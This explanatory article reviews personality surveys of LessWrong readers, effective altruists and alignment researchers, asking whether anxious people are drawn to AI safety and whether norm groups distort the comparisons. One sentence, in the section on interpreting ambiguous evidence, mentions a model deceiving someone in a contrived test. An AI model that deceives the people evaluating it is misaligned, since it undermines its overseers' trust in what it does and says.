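# Are anxious or scrupulous people drawn to AI safety and the rationalist community?

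## What does it mean to say that temperament selects people into AI safety?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Many of its researchers came to it through the rationalist community or effective altruism. Some observers suspect that all three groups attract people who are anxious or scrupulous (excessively and distressingly concerned about whether they are acting morally), and that their high estimates of the probability of catastrophe partly reflect temperament. This suspicion is hard to test because it mixes the question of who joins with the effects of hearing the arguments and of spending a career thinking about extinction.

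### The three communities

The rationalist community formed around blogs. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well, and Yudkowsky's essays there on probability and cognitive bias are still the community's shared reading. The site is also one of the main places where people argue about AI risk. The psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander started a second hub, Slate Star Codex, in 2013 and replaced it with Astral Codex Ten (ACX) in 2021. That blog covers topics including science, psychiatry and politics, and has a large, loose readership. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports that 5,975 people filled in that year's reader survey.

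Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, usually through donations or the choice of a career. Its members disagree about how much to prioritize causes such as global poverty, farmed animals, pandemics and AI. A committed effective altruist may give a tenth of their income to malaria charities and rarely think about AI. Researchers regularly survey the movement about these priorities. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports that the 2024 survey had roughly 1,850 respondents.

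AI safety researchers work at AI companies, universities, institutes and small nonprofits, where they run experiments on AI models, study what happens inside them, or write policy. Anyone can read LessWrong, but becoming a safety researcher usually requires a fellowship, a grant or a job offer, so funders and employers partly determine who enters the field.

These groups overlap heavily, and one person may well read LessWrong, donate on EA principles and work on AI safety. But belonging to one of them is a poor guide to how much someone worries about AI. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that, of the ACX readers surveyed in 2025, 17% were extremely worried about existential risk from AI, 26% were somewhat worried, 22% were neutral, 22% were not very worried and 13% were not worried at all. We therefore can't assume that a finding about ACX readers also applies to concerned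 researchers, meaning people who work on AI risk because they think a catastrophe is a serious possibility.

The same analysis cites the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American adults, in which 68% were somewhat or extremely worried in 2024 about AI taking people's jobs. This doesn't show that ACX readers are calmer about AI than the general public, because the American question was only about jobs.

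### Four measures of "anxious"

Psychologists mostly describe personality with the Big Five, five broad traits they found through factor analysis, which identifies characteristics that tend to occur together. *The Relationship between Big Five Personality Traits and Depression* lists them with typical adjectives: openness (imaginative, independent-minded), conscientiousness (orderly, responsible), extraversion (energetic, talkative), agreeableness (cooperative, trusting) and neuroticism (easily upset, not calm). Neuroticism, the most relevant trait here, is the tendency to feel negative emotions easily and often, and its opposite is emotional stability. It includes irritability and gloom as well as worry, so two people with the same score can behave quite differently.

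Trait anxiety is narrower, at least by definition. It is a lasting tendency to see situations as threatening and react to them with anxiety, whereas state anxiety is how anxious somebody feels right now. The usual questionnaire for both is the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, by Charles Spielberger and colleagues. It has 20 items on how respondents feel at the moment and 20 on how they "generally" feel, according to *Examining the potential of VR program Tilt Brush in reducing anxiety*.

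A diagnosed disorder, such as generalised anxiety disorder, is different from a temperament. A diagnosis means that a clinician judged a person's symptoms severe and lasting enough to meet a set of criteria, so whether someone reports one on a survey depends partly on whether they have seen a clinician.

A group can score high on one of these measures and average on another. Neuroticism and trait anxiety come closest to measuring the same thing. *Resting‐State EEG Aperiodic Activity and Negative Affective Vulnerability* (2026) reports a statistical model that included the Big Five and explained 59% of the variation in trait anxiety, leaving about two-fifths unexplained. Neuroticism was the strongest predictor, followed by low conscientiousness.

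The trait-anxiety scale also picks up depression. *What Lies Beneath Trait-Anxiety?* classifies 13 of the scale's 20 items as reflecting depression (such as "I feel like a failure") and seven as reflecting anxiety. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* (2025) treats the score as a measure of general negative feeling, citing a meta-analysis in which people with diagnosed depression scored higher than people with anxiety disorders. A community with a lot of depression and little anxiety could therefore appear anxious on this scale.

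In a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, described a survey by his team. They had asked people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes about the psychological side of the job, and between 60 and 110 answered each question. Of these, 54% reported anxiety or worry around their work, but very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Most of them could be called anxious if the word means worrying about work, and hardly any if it means having an anxiety disorder, but neither result measures temperament.

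### Gaps between groups, links between traits

Studies in this literature often report the standardised difference, d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores around the average. Suppose a neuroticism questionnaire has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the norm group, the sample used for comparison. If the members of a community average 54, then d = (54 − 50) / 10 = 0.4.

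If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations means that the average member scores higher than about 66% of the norm group. A randomly chosen member would outscore a randomly chosen person from the norm group only about 61% of the time. But this modest difference in averages more than doubles the share of people scoring above 70, from about 2.3% of the norm group to about 5.5% of members. Someone who meets a few members in real distress may be noticing this larger share of high scorers.

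The norm group needs as much scrutiny as the members. If people of the same age, sex and education average 53 on this questionnaire, the same community is only 0.1 above them, and demographics explain most of the apparent difference.

The correlation coefficient, r, describes how closely two quantities move together across people. It runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to +1. If anxiety and stated estimates of AI catastrophe correlate at 0.2, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, then people one standard deviation more anxious than average will, on average, give estimates 0.2 × 25 = 5 points higher. Squaring r gives the share of variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, which is 4% in this example.

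*The Detrimental Impact of Maladaptive Personality on Public Mental Health* counts a d above 0.8 or an r above 0.5 as large, and puts the association between neuroticism and the common mental disorders in that range. Yet in *The impact of anxiety and depression levels on the Big Five* (2025), neuroticism correlated at only 0.325 with the Beck Anxiety Inventory, a checklist of recent anxiety symptoms, which means the two share about 11% of their variation. How a community's members have been feeling lately may therefore be a poor guide to their temperament.

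### Four explanations and what they predict

If a survey found that members of these communities were more anxious and more worried about AI than comparable people, at least four explanations would fit.

One possible explanation is selection by temperament, meaning that anxious people are more likely to join, be accepted, stay, or answer the survey. Another is selection by belief, in which people join because they already think the risk is high, whatever their temperament. A third is exposure, in which the arguments raise the risk estimates of people who encounter and study them. A fourth is strain, in which believing in the danger, or working on it every day, makes people anxious who were not anxious before.

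Taken one at a time, they predict different things:

| Explanation | Temperament before joining | Stated estimates | Change after joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by temperament | Future members are already more anxious than similar people who never join | Anxious people give higher estimates than calm people who know the arguments equally well | Little change in anxiety |
| Selection by belief | No difference | High before joining, in calm and anxious members alike | Little change in estimates or anxiety |
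| Exposure | No difference | Ordinary at first, then higher with study, in calm and anxious people alike | Estimates rise as people learn the arguments; anxiety need not |
| Strain | No difference | High estimates come before the anxiety | Anxiety rises, and may ease when people leave the work |

Selection by temperament is the only one of the four explanations that accounts for both the anxiety and the high estimates, which is probably much of its appeal. Selection by belief and exposure explain the worry about AI but not why members would be anxious people in general. Strain explains the anxiety but presupposes the belief. More than one explanation can be true, which makes them hard to tell apart. If somebody reads the arguments, comes to believe them and then becomes anxious, exposure followed by strain produces the same pattern at a single point in time as selection by temperament.

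A survey taken at a single time can't show whether anxiety raises people's stated estimates of AI risk or the estimates make them anxious, because the two would correlate either way. A clean test would measure people before they encountered the arguments and again some years later. Trait questionnaires help a little because their scores are fairly stable. *What Lies Beneath Trait-Anxiety?* gives test-retest correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. But someone who has been frightened about AI for five years may be thinking of those years when a questionnaire asks how they "generally" feel.

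In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenberg described being a lifelong worrier who looks for what could go wrong. Greenberg also expected topics this large and morally loaded to make many people without that disposition constantly vigilant. If both explanations hold across the field, a count of its anxious members will include some who were anxious before they joined and others who became anxious afterward.

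Attrition also makes selection harder to measure. In the same survey, 45% had at least considered leaving or cutting back. If the most anxious people leave first, a survey of current members will make the people who joined seem less anxious than they were.

### The two links

For temperament to distort what a community believes about AI, two things must be true. First, members must differ in temperament from comparable people because of who joins and stays, not because of what membership does to them. Second, temperament must affect estimates, so that a more anxious person who sees the same evidence and arguments arrives at a higher probability. The size of the distortion depends roughly on the product of these two effects, so if either is zero, there is no distortion.

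Either link can fail while the other holds. If a community had many anxious members but their anxiety didn't affect their estimates, it would have a mental health problem but no particular forecasting problem. If anxiety raised people's estimates but members were no more anxious than anyone else, temperament would help explain why members disagree with one another, but it wouldn't change their average. If anxiety raised estimates and members were calmer than comparable people, selection by temperament would be making the community's average too low.

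"Too low" and "biased" here mean only that the group's average differs from what people of ordinary temperament would conclude from the same evidence. People of ordinary temperament can also be wrong, so this difference doesn't show how dangerous AI is. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, suggested that problems of this size probably deserve more worry than people give them. If she is right, an anxious group might be closer to the truth than a calm one.

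The trait also has to be the same in both links. Evidence that members are unusually scrupulous and that people high in neuroticism give higher estimates does not show that the community is biased. The two traits are easy to confuse when both are called "anxious".

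## Why might anxious people join, and why might they stay away?

The suspicion that anxious people gravitate to AI safety comes mostly from forum posts, usually by members of the communities being described. One LessWrong contributor, who had worked on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), wondered whether people who know the same arguments disagree about AI because they differ in how they judge risk in general. The contributor guessed that high concern about AI would be most common among homebodies with "high anxiety" and "low trust of strangers", and low concern among calm, trusting thrill seekers, and then asked readers to describe themselves.

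The few answers fit the guess badly. One respondent was extremely concerned by the general public's standards, but used to play poker for a living, enjoyed climbing and scuba diving, and reported very low neuroticism. Another had medium-to-high concern, had started a tech company and reported nothing unusual. A third was cautious in everyday life but only moderately concerned about AI. The person who had asked the question fit best, reporting high concern, low risk tolerance, a tendency to anxiety and past obsessive-compulsive disorder. Four volunteers can't settle the question, but the poker player is a counterexample to the idea that only anxious people worry about AI.

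AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* contains a more cautious explanation. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists, and both groups scored higher on neuroticism than its norm group. The company suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion and aversion to risk "may be part of what motivates interest" in these causes, but that the same traits might stop people from doing bold work. It proposed this explanation after seeing the scores, so they can't be used to test it.

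The LessWrong post *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* lists several psychiatric diagnoses to describe the type of personality that finds apocalypse stories appealing. It doesn't measure anyone, so the list is very weak evidence. More usefully, it suggests that people who tolerate uncertainty badly may find a powerful, autonomous intelligence especially frightening.

### What could draw anxious people in

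To join a movement about a danger, a person first has to notice the danger and keep reading about it. Anxious people notice threats more readily, at least in the laboratory. In a common experiment, a threatening picture and a neutral one appear briefly side by side, and then a dot appears where one of them was. People who find the dot faster when it replaces the threat were probably already looking there. *Anxiety, Cognitive Biases, and Evaluative Conditioning* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 170 studies of attention to threat, in which anxious people showed more of this bias than non-anxious people (d = 0.45) when the threat stayed on screen for half a second or less. If scores follow a bell curve, about a third of non-anxious people show more of this bias than the average anxious person.

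Calm people may need a stronger threat to catch their attention. In *Content specificity of attentional bias to COVID-19 threat-related information in trait anxiety*, people low in trait anxiety paid no special attention to words about the pandemic, and the researchers suspected that words were too mild to affect them. Warnings about AI have also reached people mostly as words, so perhaps anxious readers were quicker to take an interest. But these experiments measure only initial attention, such as half a second of looking at a picture, and not whether someone will read a 10,000-word essay and change careers.

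Readers have to decide what the evidence means, and anxious people tend to interpret ambiguity negatively. Psychologists test this with sentences such as "The doctor examined little Emma's growth". According to *Trait Anxiety Is Associated with Negative Interpretations When Resolving Valence Ambiguity*, anxious people are more likely to think that Emma has cancer than that the doctor measured her height. Stuijfzand, Creswell and colleagues (2017), in *Is anxiety associated with negative interpretations of ambiguity in children and adolescents?*, combined 77 studies of young people and found a d of 0.62 for the link between anxiety and negative interpretation. They describe the link in adults as robust.

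Evidence about AI is often ambiguous, which leaves room for this bias. If a model deceives someone in a contrived test, that may be an early sign of danger or a response to an obviously fictional scenario. An anxious reader might also understand a reassuring safety result without feeling reassured. *Negative interpretation bias and emotional responses to positive contexts* describes a similar pattern in an experiment where socially anxious people recognised happy faces correctly but found them less approachable than other people did.

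The bias doesn't always appear. In a small experiment with faces that blended anger and happiness, *The role of state and trait anxiety* reports no clear overall effect of trait anxiety on how readily people saw anger. But people high in trait anxiety did see more anger when the experimenters had also raised their state anxiety. A temperamentally anxious person may therefore interpret AI news more darkly only when they already feel anxious.

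Another suggestion is that some people can't dismiss a small chance of disaster. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a first-person post on the EA Forum, traces this to the way people write numbers. Effective altruists describe the possible size of the future in powers of ten, where enormous figures look normal, but they state probabilities as percentages, where a long row of zeros after the decimal point looks silly. Someone who rounds one in a billion up to one in a thousand for this reason makes their estimate of the expected benefit of preventing the disaster a million times larger.

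A calm person could also make that mistake, and the post gives no evidence that anxious people make it more often. The mistake also wouldn't explain why people state high estimates, because somebody who lies awake over a one-in-a-thousand chance still thinks the chance is one in a thousand. The post's writer also admits to wanting a life of objective significance. That motive, like a sense of moral obligation, could bring people into the field whether or not they are anxious.

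The last proposed attraction is relief. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, speculates that many clever people carry a terror from infancy and experience it as a fact about the world. Valentine, who joined the rationalist community in 2011, suggests that when such people meet and agree that everything is dire, each of them feels heard but none feels comforted, so the alarm grows. Valentine isn't sure this is happening and concedes that the idea would be hard to disprove if it were false. The essay's example of relief is also an awkward fit for this explanation, because the comfort came from someone outside the community who didn't share the fear. At a retreat, Valentine was explaining how humanity ignores its real problems when a facilitator, who didn't follow all of it, offered a hug, and Valentine cried and felt better.

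Some readers of an earlier essay by Valentine on the same theme recognised themselves in it, while others said that their inner lives were nothing like what it described and that they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. One reader remembered having an incapacitating fear of death at the age of five, first wanting to do something about it, and finally trying to years later. That single memory is about as close as the evidence comes to showing that people join because acting brings relief. Valentine expects urgent work to burn people out if it seems to achieve nothing, so any relief may depend on visible progress.

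### What could keep them away

Fear can also make people stop reading. *Dynamics of Attentional Bias to Threat in Anxious Adults* (Zvielli, Bernstein and Koster, 2014) tested 106 people with high trait anxiety on a version of the dot experiment, using pictures that included angry faces, attacking dogs and pointed weapons. Of these people, 34% turned their attention towards threats, 20.8% turned it away, and another 34% did one or the other depending on the kind of threat. Someone's anxiety is therefore a poor guide to whether they will seek out or avoid essays on human extinction.

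One reader of Valentine's earlier essay skimmed it, felt awful and refused to read it properly. They also described limiting their involvement with existential risk to an amount they could sustain. People who drop the subject altogether won't appear in a survey of the field. Calm people also look away from threats. In *Attentional biases toward threat*, Sagliano, Trojano and colleagues (2014) found that threats caught the attention of highly anxious people within a tenth of a second, while people low in trait anxiety tended to avoid them a moment later. Avoidance probably reduces the number of both anxious and calm people in the field, but nobody has measured which group loses more.

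A commenter on the EA Forum suggested some practical reasons anxious people might stay away. Much of the work depends on temporary grants, which anxious people may find hard to live with. Effective altruists also expect one another to tolerate risk. And people who keep asking whether their work is effective have more to worry about than people who assume that all charity does good.

AE Studio's survey gives a rough check on two of these ideas. AE Studio offered to donate $40 for each alignment researcher who was then funded by a grant, and the donations it lists cover 93 of the roughly 125 who answered. If insecure funding kept most anxious people out, this sample should have looked calm. It didn't, though that result depends on AE Studio's norm group. The norm of taking risks hasn't filled the field with risk-seekers, since fewer than 15% of either group had a strong taste for risk.

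The same commenter compared effective altruism to air traffic control. Controlling air traffic seems likely to make people anxious, so anxious people may choose another career or fail the psychological tests. An outsider who saw tense controllers at work would then conclude that they are anxious by temperament, when they may be calmer than most people.

The evidence supports the comparison fairly well. Smith's *Stress, Anxiety, and the Air Traffic Control Specialist* (1980) reviewed a decade of research for the US Federal Aviation Administration. On a trait-anxiety scale from 20 to 80, 198 controllers averaged 30.3, against 35.8 for 1,303 men who weren't controllers, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The controllers' state anxiety rose during a shift, more than twice as much on shifts they called difficult as on easy ones. Smith found similar rises among engineers and other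 workers, and concluded that controllers aren't under unusual stress. That might be because the job is easier than it looks, or because the people who would suffer in it go elsewhere.

### Joining, getting accepted and staying

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed a model of why people end up in some organisations and not others. AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework* summarises its three stages: people apply to organisations that suit them (attraction), organisations hire people who resemble existing members (selection), and those who fit badly leave (attrition). Over time the members become more alike. Schneider's "selection" means only the organisation's choice of whom to admit, whereas selection by temperament, as defined earlier, can happen at any of these stages.

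Air traffic control is an example of all three. *Relationships of Anxiety Scores to Academy and Field Training Performance* (Collins, Schroeder and Nye, 1989) reports questionnaire results from 1,790 trainees in their first day or two at the American academy. Male trainees averaged 14.75 for trait anxiety on a scale from 10 to 40, about 0.7 standard deviations below the male college student average of 17.88. Training had barely begun, so it can't explain the gap. But new recruits have a reason to seem calm to their employer, which may have exaggerated the difference.

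The academy then widened the difference. It failed 38.7% of the trainees who scored 20 or more, compared with 28.1% of those with the lowest possible score. Another 14.6% of the high scorers withdrew or didn't finish, compared with 9.0% of the lowest scorers. High scorers made up 11.1% of entrants but only 8.3% of those still on the same career track in July 1988. A score of 20 was only about a point above the average for students and navy recruits, so a large minority of ordinary young people would have scored that high, and most of the filtering had therefore happened before training began.

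The mechanisms proposed for AI safety act at these same stages:

| Stage | Could raise the share of anxious people | Could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction: who takes an interest and applies | Quick attention to threats; dark readings of ambiguous evidence; trouble dismissing small chances; hope of relief | Avoidance of frightening material; dislike of insecure grants and risky bets |
| Selection: whom funders and employers accept | A preference for applicants who share the interviewer's alarm | A preference for boldness or optimism |
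| Attrition: who leaves | Relief in company or in useful work, which keeps anxious people in | Exhaustion and constant fear, which drive them out |

Nearly all the proposed explanations concern attraction rather than selection. But AE Studio found that many leaders of alignment organisations were extremely optimistic by temperament. If they hire people like themselves, as Schneider's model predicts, they will tend to reject gloomy applicants. LessWrong hardly selects its readers, so a filter like the academy's at these organisations could make safety researchers calmer than the readers they come from.

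Research on ordinary employers gives some reason to focus on attraction. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, followed personality in organisations over time and separated the effects of attraction, selection and attrition. Selection did most to make colleagues alike, but attraction did most to make organisations differ from one another, and those differences grew more strongly on neuroticism than on any other trait. A community could therefore quite plausibly end up unusual in neuroticism because of who finds it appealing. The finding doesn't show whether a particular community will end up more or less anxious than average.

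Other evidence for attraction is weaker. In *Do People Make the Place?*, people who chose different job offers from the same two organisations differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured. A survey of current members couldn't separate the stages. When the EA Forum commenter raised the comparison with air traffic control, one of the researchers behind an EA personality survey replied that telling attraction from attrition would require measuring personality over several years and tracking who dropped out.

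### Alarm without anxiety

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thinks that warnings of human extinction are based more on science fiction than on science. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch, he describes people who make mild statements about the dangers of AI and receive attention, praise or other rewards, which encourage them to make stronger statements. After a few rounds, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said, and they keep going. Ng also lists commercial motives, such as impressing investors with how powerful a product is or burdening competitors with regulation, but he does not mention temperament.

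Ng offers personal observation and no data, and says in the same letter that any particular person's motives are hard to guess. The same process could also affect skeptics, since someone applauded for mocking the danger has the same reasons to keep mocking it. Still, unlike selection by temperament, Ng's account predicts that future alarmists start out no more anxious than anybody else, that their statements get stronger over time, and that the effect is largest among people with an audience. People's answers to an anonymous survey, which can't win them applause, should also be milder than their public statements, unless the need for consistency has changed their private beliefs.

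People can also become more alarmed without any reward. The writer of *Cutting AI Safety down to size* describes their sense of existential risk rising to about 60%, partly because of events but mainly because they felt scared and powerless about AI every day. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), another writer recalls being intellectually convinced by the arguments for years and getting more involved in AI safety, while deep down doubting that catastrophe was plausible any time soon. An essay by Yudkowsky had frightened this writer in 2022, but the danger began to feel real only after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both writers became more alarmed after joining, for reasons that a personality test taken when they joined would not have detected.

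## How do members' personalities compare with other people's?

Three surveys of these communities have included a Big Five test, and their results for neuroticism conflict. LessWrong readers in 2012 and male effective altruists in 2018 scored lower than the norm groups, while alignment researchers and effective altruists in 2024 scored higher. The 2024 survey is the newest and the only one that sampled alignment researchers, but its norm group is the most unusual of the three and might by itself explain the higher scores.

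### Two calm results and one anxious one

LessWrong's 2012 survey of its readers received 1,195 responses. Nearly 90% of respondents were men, their average age was about 28, and almost half read the site without posting. Few were researchers concerned about AI. Asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100, 13.5% chose unfriendly AI and 23% chose an engineered pandemic.

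The survey linked to an online version of the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire, and respondents reported the percentiles it gave them. Only 449 reported one for neuroticism. The mean was the 36.6th percentile and the median was the 27th, so the typical respondent scored lower on neuroticism than 73% of the norm group. Still, a quarter of them were at the 60th percentile or above. The survey's author didn't trust these results. Several respondents had found theirs confusing or unlike what other tests had told them, and people who take personality tests online are probably an unusual comparison group.

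The 2018 result has a bigger sample and a better comparison. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys effective altruists, put personality scales in an optional section of that year's EA Survey. About 1,500 people completed the Ten Item Personality Inventory (TIPI), which measures each of the Big Five traits with two items. For neuroticism, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they were "anxious, easily upset" and "calm, emotionally stable", with the second item reverse-scored. The average was 3.12, with a standard deviation of 1.53.

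Rethink Priorities compared effective altruists with other people of the same age and sex, because women tend to score higher than men on neuroticism and younger adults higher than older ones. It found that male effective altruists scored lower than other men, but reported no such difference for women. For men aged 31 to 40, the gap was 0.366 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.231 to 0.500), so the average effective altruist in this group scored lower than about 64% of the men in the comparison group. The published gap for men aged 21 to 30 is similar, at 0.388, but its interval (0.255 to 0.421) isn't centred on the estimate, so at least one of those numbers is probably a mistake.

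AE Studio surveyed its two groups in early 2024. Among the effective altruists, it made donations only for those who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Both groups differed from the norm more in neuroticism than in any other trait, but AE Studio didn't report by how much. It also described both groups as only "moderately neurotic", so their scores look high mainly because the norm group's scores were low.

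The surveys disagree about other traits too:

| Trait | LessWrong 2012 (average percentile) | EA Survey 2018 (average from 1 to 7, and differences reported from the norm) | AE Studio 2024 (compared with the norm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 36.6 | 3.12; men lower | Both groups higher |
| Extraversion | 30.3 | 3.74; none | Both groups higher |
| Openness | 60.6 | 5.48; none | Both groups higher |
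| Conscientiousness | 35.2 | 4.95; younger men and older women higher | Both groups higher |
| Agreeableness | 41.0 | 4.54; none | Effective altruists higher; alignment researchers about the same |

### The Brazilian norm group

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) say in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that their general-population figures came from the paper that validated their Big Five scales. Rethink Priorities identified that paper as *Evaluating the complete (44-item), short (20-item) and ultra-short (10-item) versions* (Mastrascusa, Antunes and colleagues, 2023) and noted that its sample appeared to be entirely Brazilian.

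The sample consisted of 3,565 adults in Brazil, 44% of them from a single state, who answered a Portuguese version of the questionnaire between September and November 2020. The researchers recruited them through social media and emails to universities. The paper reports that 71.5% were women, but its count of 2,788 women is 78% of the sample.

The Brazilian volunteers' average for neuroticism was strikingly low. On the 20-item version it was 2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.2, on a scale that runs from 0 to 5 in the paper's table, so it was 40% of the way up the scale. In the norms behind the online test from 2012, which a LessWrong commenter had looked up, the average was 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 54% of the way up. The Brazilian group ought to have been fairly anxious, because it was mostly female and answered during the pandemic, and that would have made it hard for the alignment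 researchers, 84% of them men, to score higher. Either the Brazilian volunteers were remarkably calm for 2020, or their scores aren't comparable with scores from English-language tests.

To see how much this matters, take someone who chooses the middle answer to every neuroticism question. On a scale from 1 to 5 this person scores 3. Against the online norms that is (3 − 3.15) / 0.85 = −0.18, or slightly calmer than average. On a scale from 0 to 5 the middle is 2.5, and against the Brazilian norms that is (2.5 − 2.0) / 1.2 = 0.42, or clearly more neurotic than average. The same commenter also gave norms for some American students. If scores follow a bell curve, the person ends up in these places:

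| Norm group | Average (standard deviation) | Middle score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online test used by LessWrong | 3.15 (0.85) | 3 | 43rd |
| 300 psychology students at Michigan State University, 79% women | 2.93 (0.73) | 3 | 54th |
| Brazilian adults | 2.0 (1.2) | 2.5 | 66th |

The scoring is also unclear. Mastrascusa and colleagues had people rate each item from 1 to 5, yet their table starts at an average of 0, which should be impossible. Berg and colleagues started their own scores at 0, presumably by converting ratings of 1 to 5 into 0 to 4. Someone who always chose the middle answer would then score 2, exactly the Brazilian average. But if the Brazilian scores are really on a scale from 1 to 5, this person should get a 3, which is at the 80th percentile. Such a mismatch would have made alignment researchers look less neurotic compared with the Brazilians, so it can't explain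 why they scored higher. The low Brazilian average is a more likely explanation.

Someone could check this without running a new survey, because the *alignment survey dashboard*, an online code repository, contains the anonymised answers from both of AE Studio's surveys. Better norms also exist, at least for the shortest version of the test. *The 10-Item Big Five Inventory* provides them from a large sample representative of German adults, with separate figures for different social groups. Germans aren't an ideal comparison for a largely English-speaking community either, but this sample wasn't recruited through Instagram.

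### The calm results also depend on their norms

LessWrong and Rethink Priorities both compared their respondents with people who had volunteered for something online. If such volunteers are unusually neurotic, people with ordinary levels of neuroticism will seem calm by comparison.

The LessWrong norms show some sign of this. The online test-takers averaged 3.15 for neuroticism, compared with 2.93 for the Michigan students. The difference is about 0.3 of the students' standard deviation, even though most of the students were women. A LessWrong reader at the 27th percentile of the online norms must have scored about 2.63, which would be at the 34th percentile among the students.

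The gap shrinks further after accounting for sex, because the online test scored everyone against the same norms and nearly all the LessWrong respondents were men. If women score 0.4 standard deviations higher than men, a fairly typical difference, the men at Michigan would average about 0.3 standard deviations below the whole group, and the typical LessWrong respondent would be only about 0.1 below those men. So LessWrong readers in 2012 could have appeared calm almost entirely because of whom the test compared them with.

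The EA Survey result is more reliable, since Rethink Priorities compared men with men of similar ages. But the comparison data came from volunteers in an online study of music preferences. If those volunteers were also about 0.3 standard deviations more neurotic than other people, most of the 0.37 gap would disappear. The 2018 survey is therefore decent evidence that effective altruists weren't unusually neurotic, and weaker evidence that the men were unusually calm. A commenter thought most of the survey's personality differences were too small to matter in practice, except probably the one in male neuroticism. One of the researchers replied that the men's lower neuroticism was notable whatever the size of the difference, because people had often predicted the opposite.

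None of the three surveys compared members with people of similar education, which would be the natural comparison for communities with so many graduates.

### Extraversion as a check

Extraversion is a useful test of AE Studio's comparison because there is other evidence of how extraverted people in these communities are. In a 2012 survey, LessWrong readers' average extraversion score was at the 30th percentile and their median was at the 22nd. The same survey asked for results from the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 types. Seven types were each reported by more than ten people, and 85% of the respondents with those types were introverts. Effective altruists in 2018 averaged 3.74 for extraversion, a little below the middle of the scale, and Rethink Priorities reported that this was no different from the norm.

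AE Studio, however, found that both alignment researchers and effective altruists were significantly more extraverted than the general population. This may be right, since about 18% of the alignment sample said they led or helped to lead an organisation, and such people may well be outgoing. But the Brazilian norm group also scored low on extraversion, at 54% of the way up the scale, compared with 58% for the online test-takers and 61% for the Michigan students. A low norm would make any group look more extraverted, just as a low norm for neuroticism would make any group look more neurotic.

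It's also odd that the effective altruists in this survey scored above the norm on all five traits, because neurotic people tend to score slightly lower on the other four. Mastrascusa and colleagues found correlations between −0.15 and −0.17 on the 20-item version, which are weak enough that a group could be high on all five. But the pattern could also come from differences in how people use the questionnaire, for example if one group agrees more readily with any statement.

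Test designers guard against this habit by reversing some items, so that agreeing lowers the score. A member of AE Studio's team said that its agreeableness questions included no reversed items. It isn't clear whether that also affected its neuroticism scores.

### What the two teams made of the conflict

Rethink Priorities treated its 2018 results as a low priority for six years, and AE Studio's survey was one of the main reasons it eventually published them. It noted that the effective altruists in its sample were less neurotic, less extraverted and less agreeable than those in AE Studio's. The two teams then discussed why in the comments on the EA Forum.

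The AE Studio team member suggested that the community might have changed over those six years. The Rethink Priorities researcher doubted it, because the mix of ages and sexes had barely changed since 2018. The change would also have to be large. If both norm groups were sound, male effective altruists would have moved from more than a third of a standard deviation below average to above average. The community did have some bad years in between, including 2022, when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor, collapsed. But personality scores are fairly stable, and the researcher said it would be surprising if EA had much effect on whether people describe themselves as "anxious, easily upset".

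The other suggestion was that AE Studio had surveyed more committed people, since it sought effective altruists who worked on a cause for at least five hours a week. Rethink Priorities tested this by looking at the roughly 250 people in its own survey who volunteered for more than five hours a week. If commitment explained the conflict, they should have been more neurotic than the rest. Their average neuroticism was instead lower than in either full sample, although the margin of error overlapped with that of the full 2018 sample. On extraversion they fell somewhere in the middle.

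The AE Studio team member accepted this as about as close to a like-for-like comparison as the two surveys allowed. The Rethink Priorities researcher was less convinced, because the subgroup was small and probably mixed committed professionals with people who had a lot of free time. People who exaggerate their hours might also exaggerate their good qualities, which would make the group look calmer than it was. The researcher preferred to judge commitment by EA Forum membership, because the forum was still a niche site in 2018. Forum members differed little from everyone else.

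The teams also disagreed about one agreeableness item in the TIPI, "critical, quarrelsome". Many effective altruists said this described them, which lowered their agreeableness scores. The AE Studio team member wondered whether they had taken it to mean thinking critically, in which case it would measure something closer to openness. The Rethink Priorities researcher checked and found essentially no correlation (−0.001) between the item and the two openness items. The researcher thought effective altruists were warm people who were happy to disagree bluntly.

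Rethink Priorities dropped the personality questions from later EA Surveys to save space, and there doesn't seem to be a Big Five survey of AI safety workers from 2025 or 2026, so AE Studio's is still the latest. Most of the alignment researchers in it didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) within five years. People who joined the field more recently because they expected it much sooner may have different temperaments.

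### Short tests and forum posts

The TIPI measures each trait with only two items, which is very few. Gosling (2003), which introduced the test, defends very short tests on the grounds that researchers often have to choose between a short test and none. Testable's guide, *TIPI*, notes that each trait's two items agree only modestly because the designers chose one ordinary item and one reversed item.

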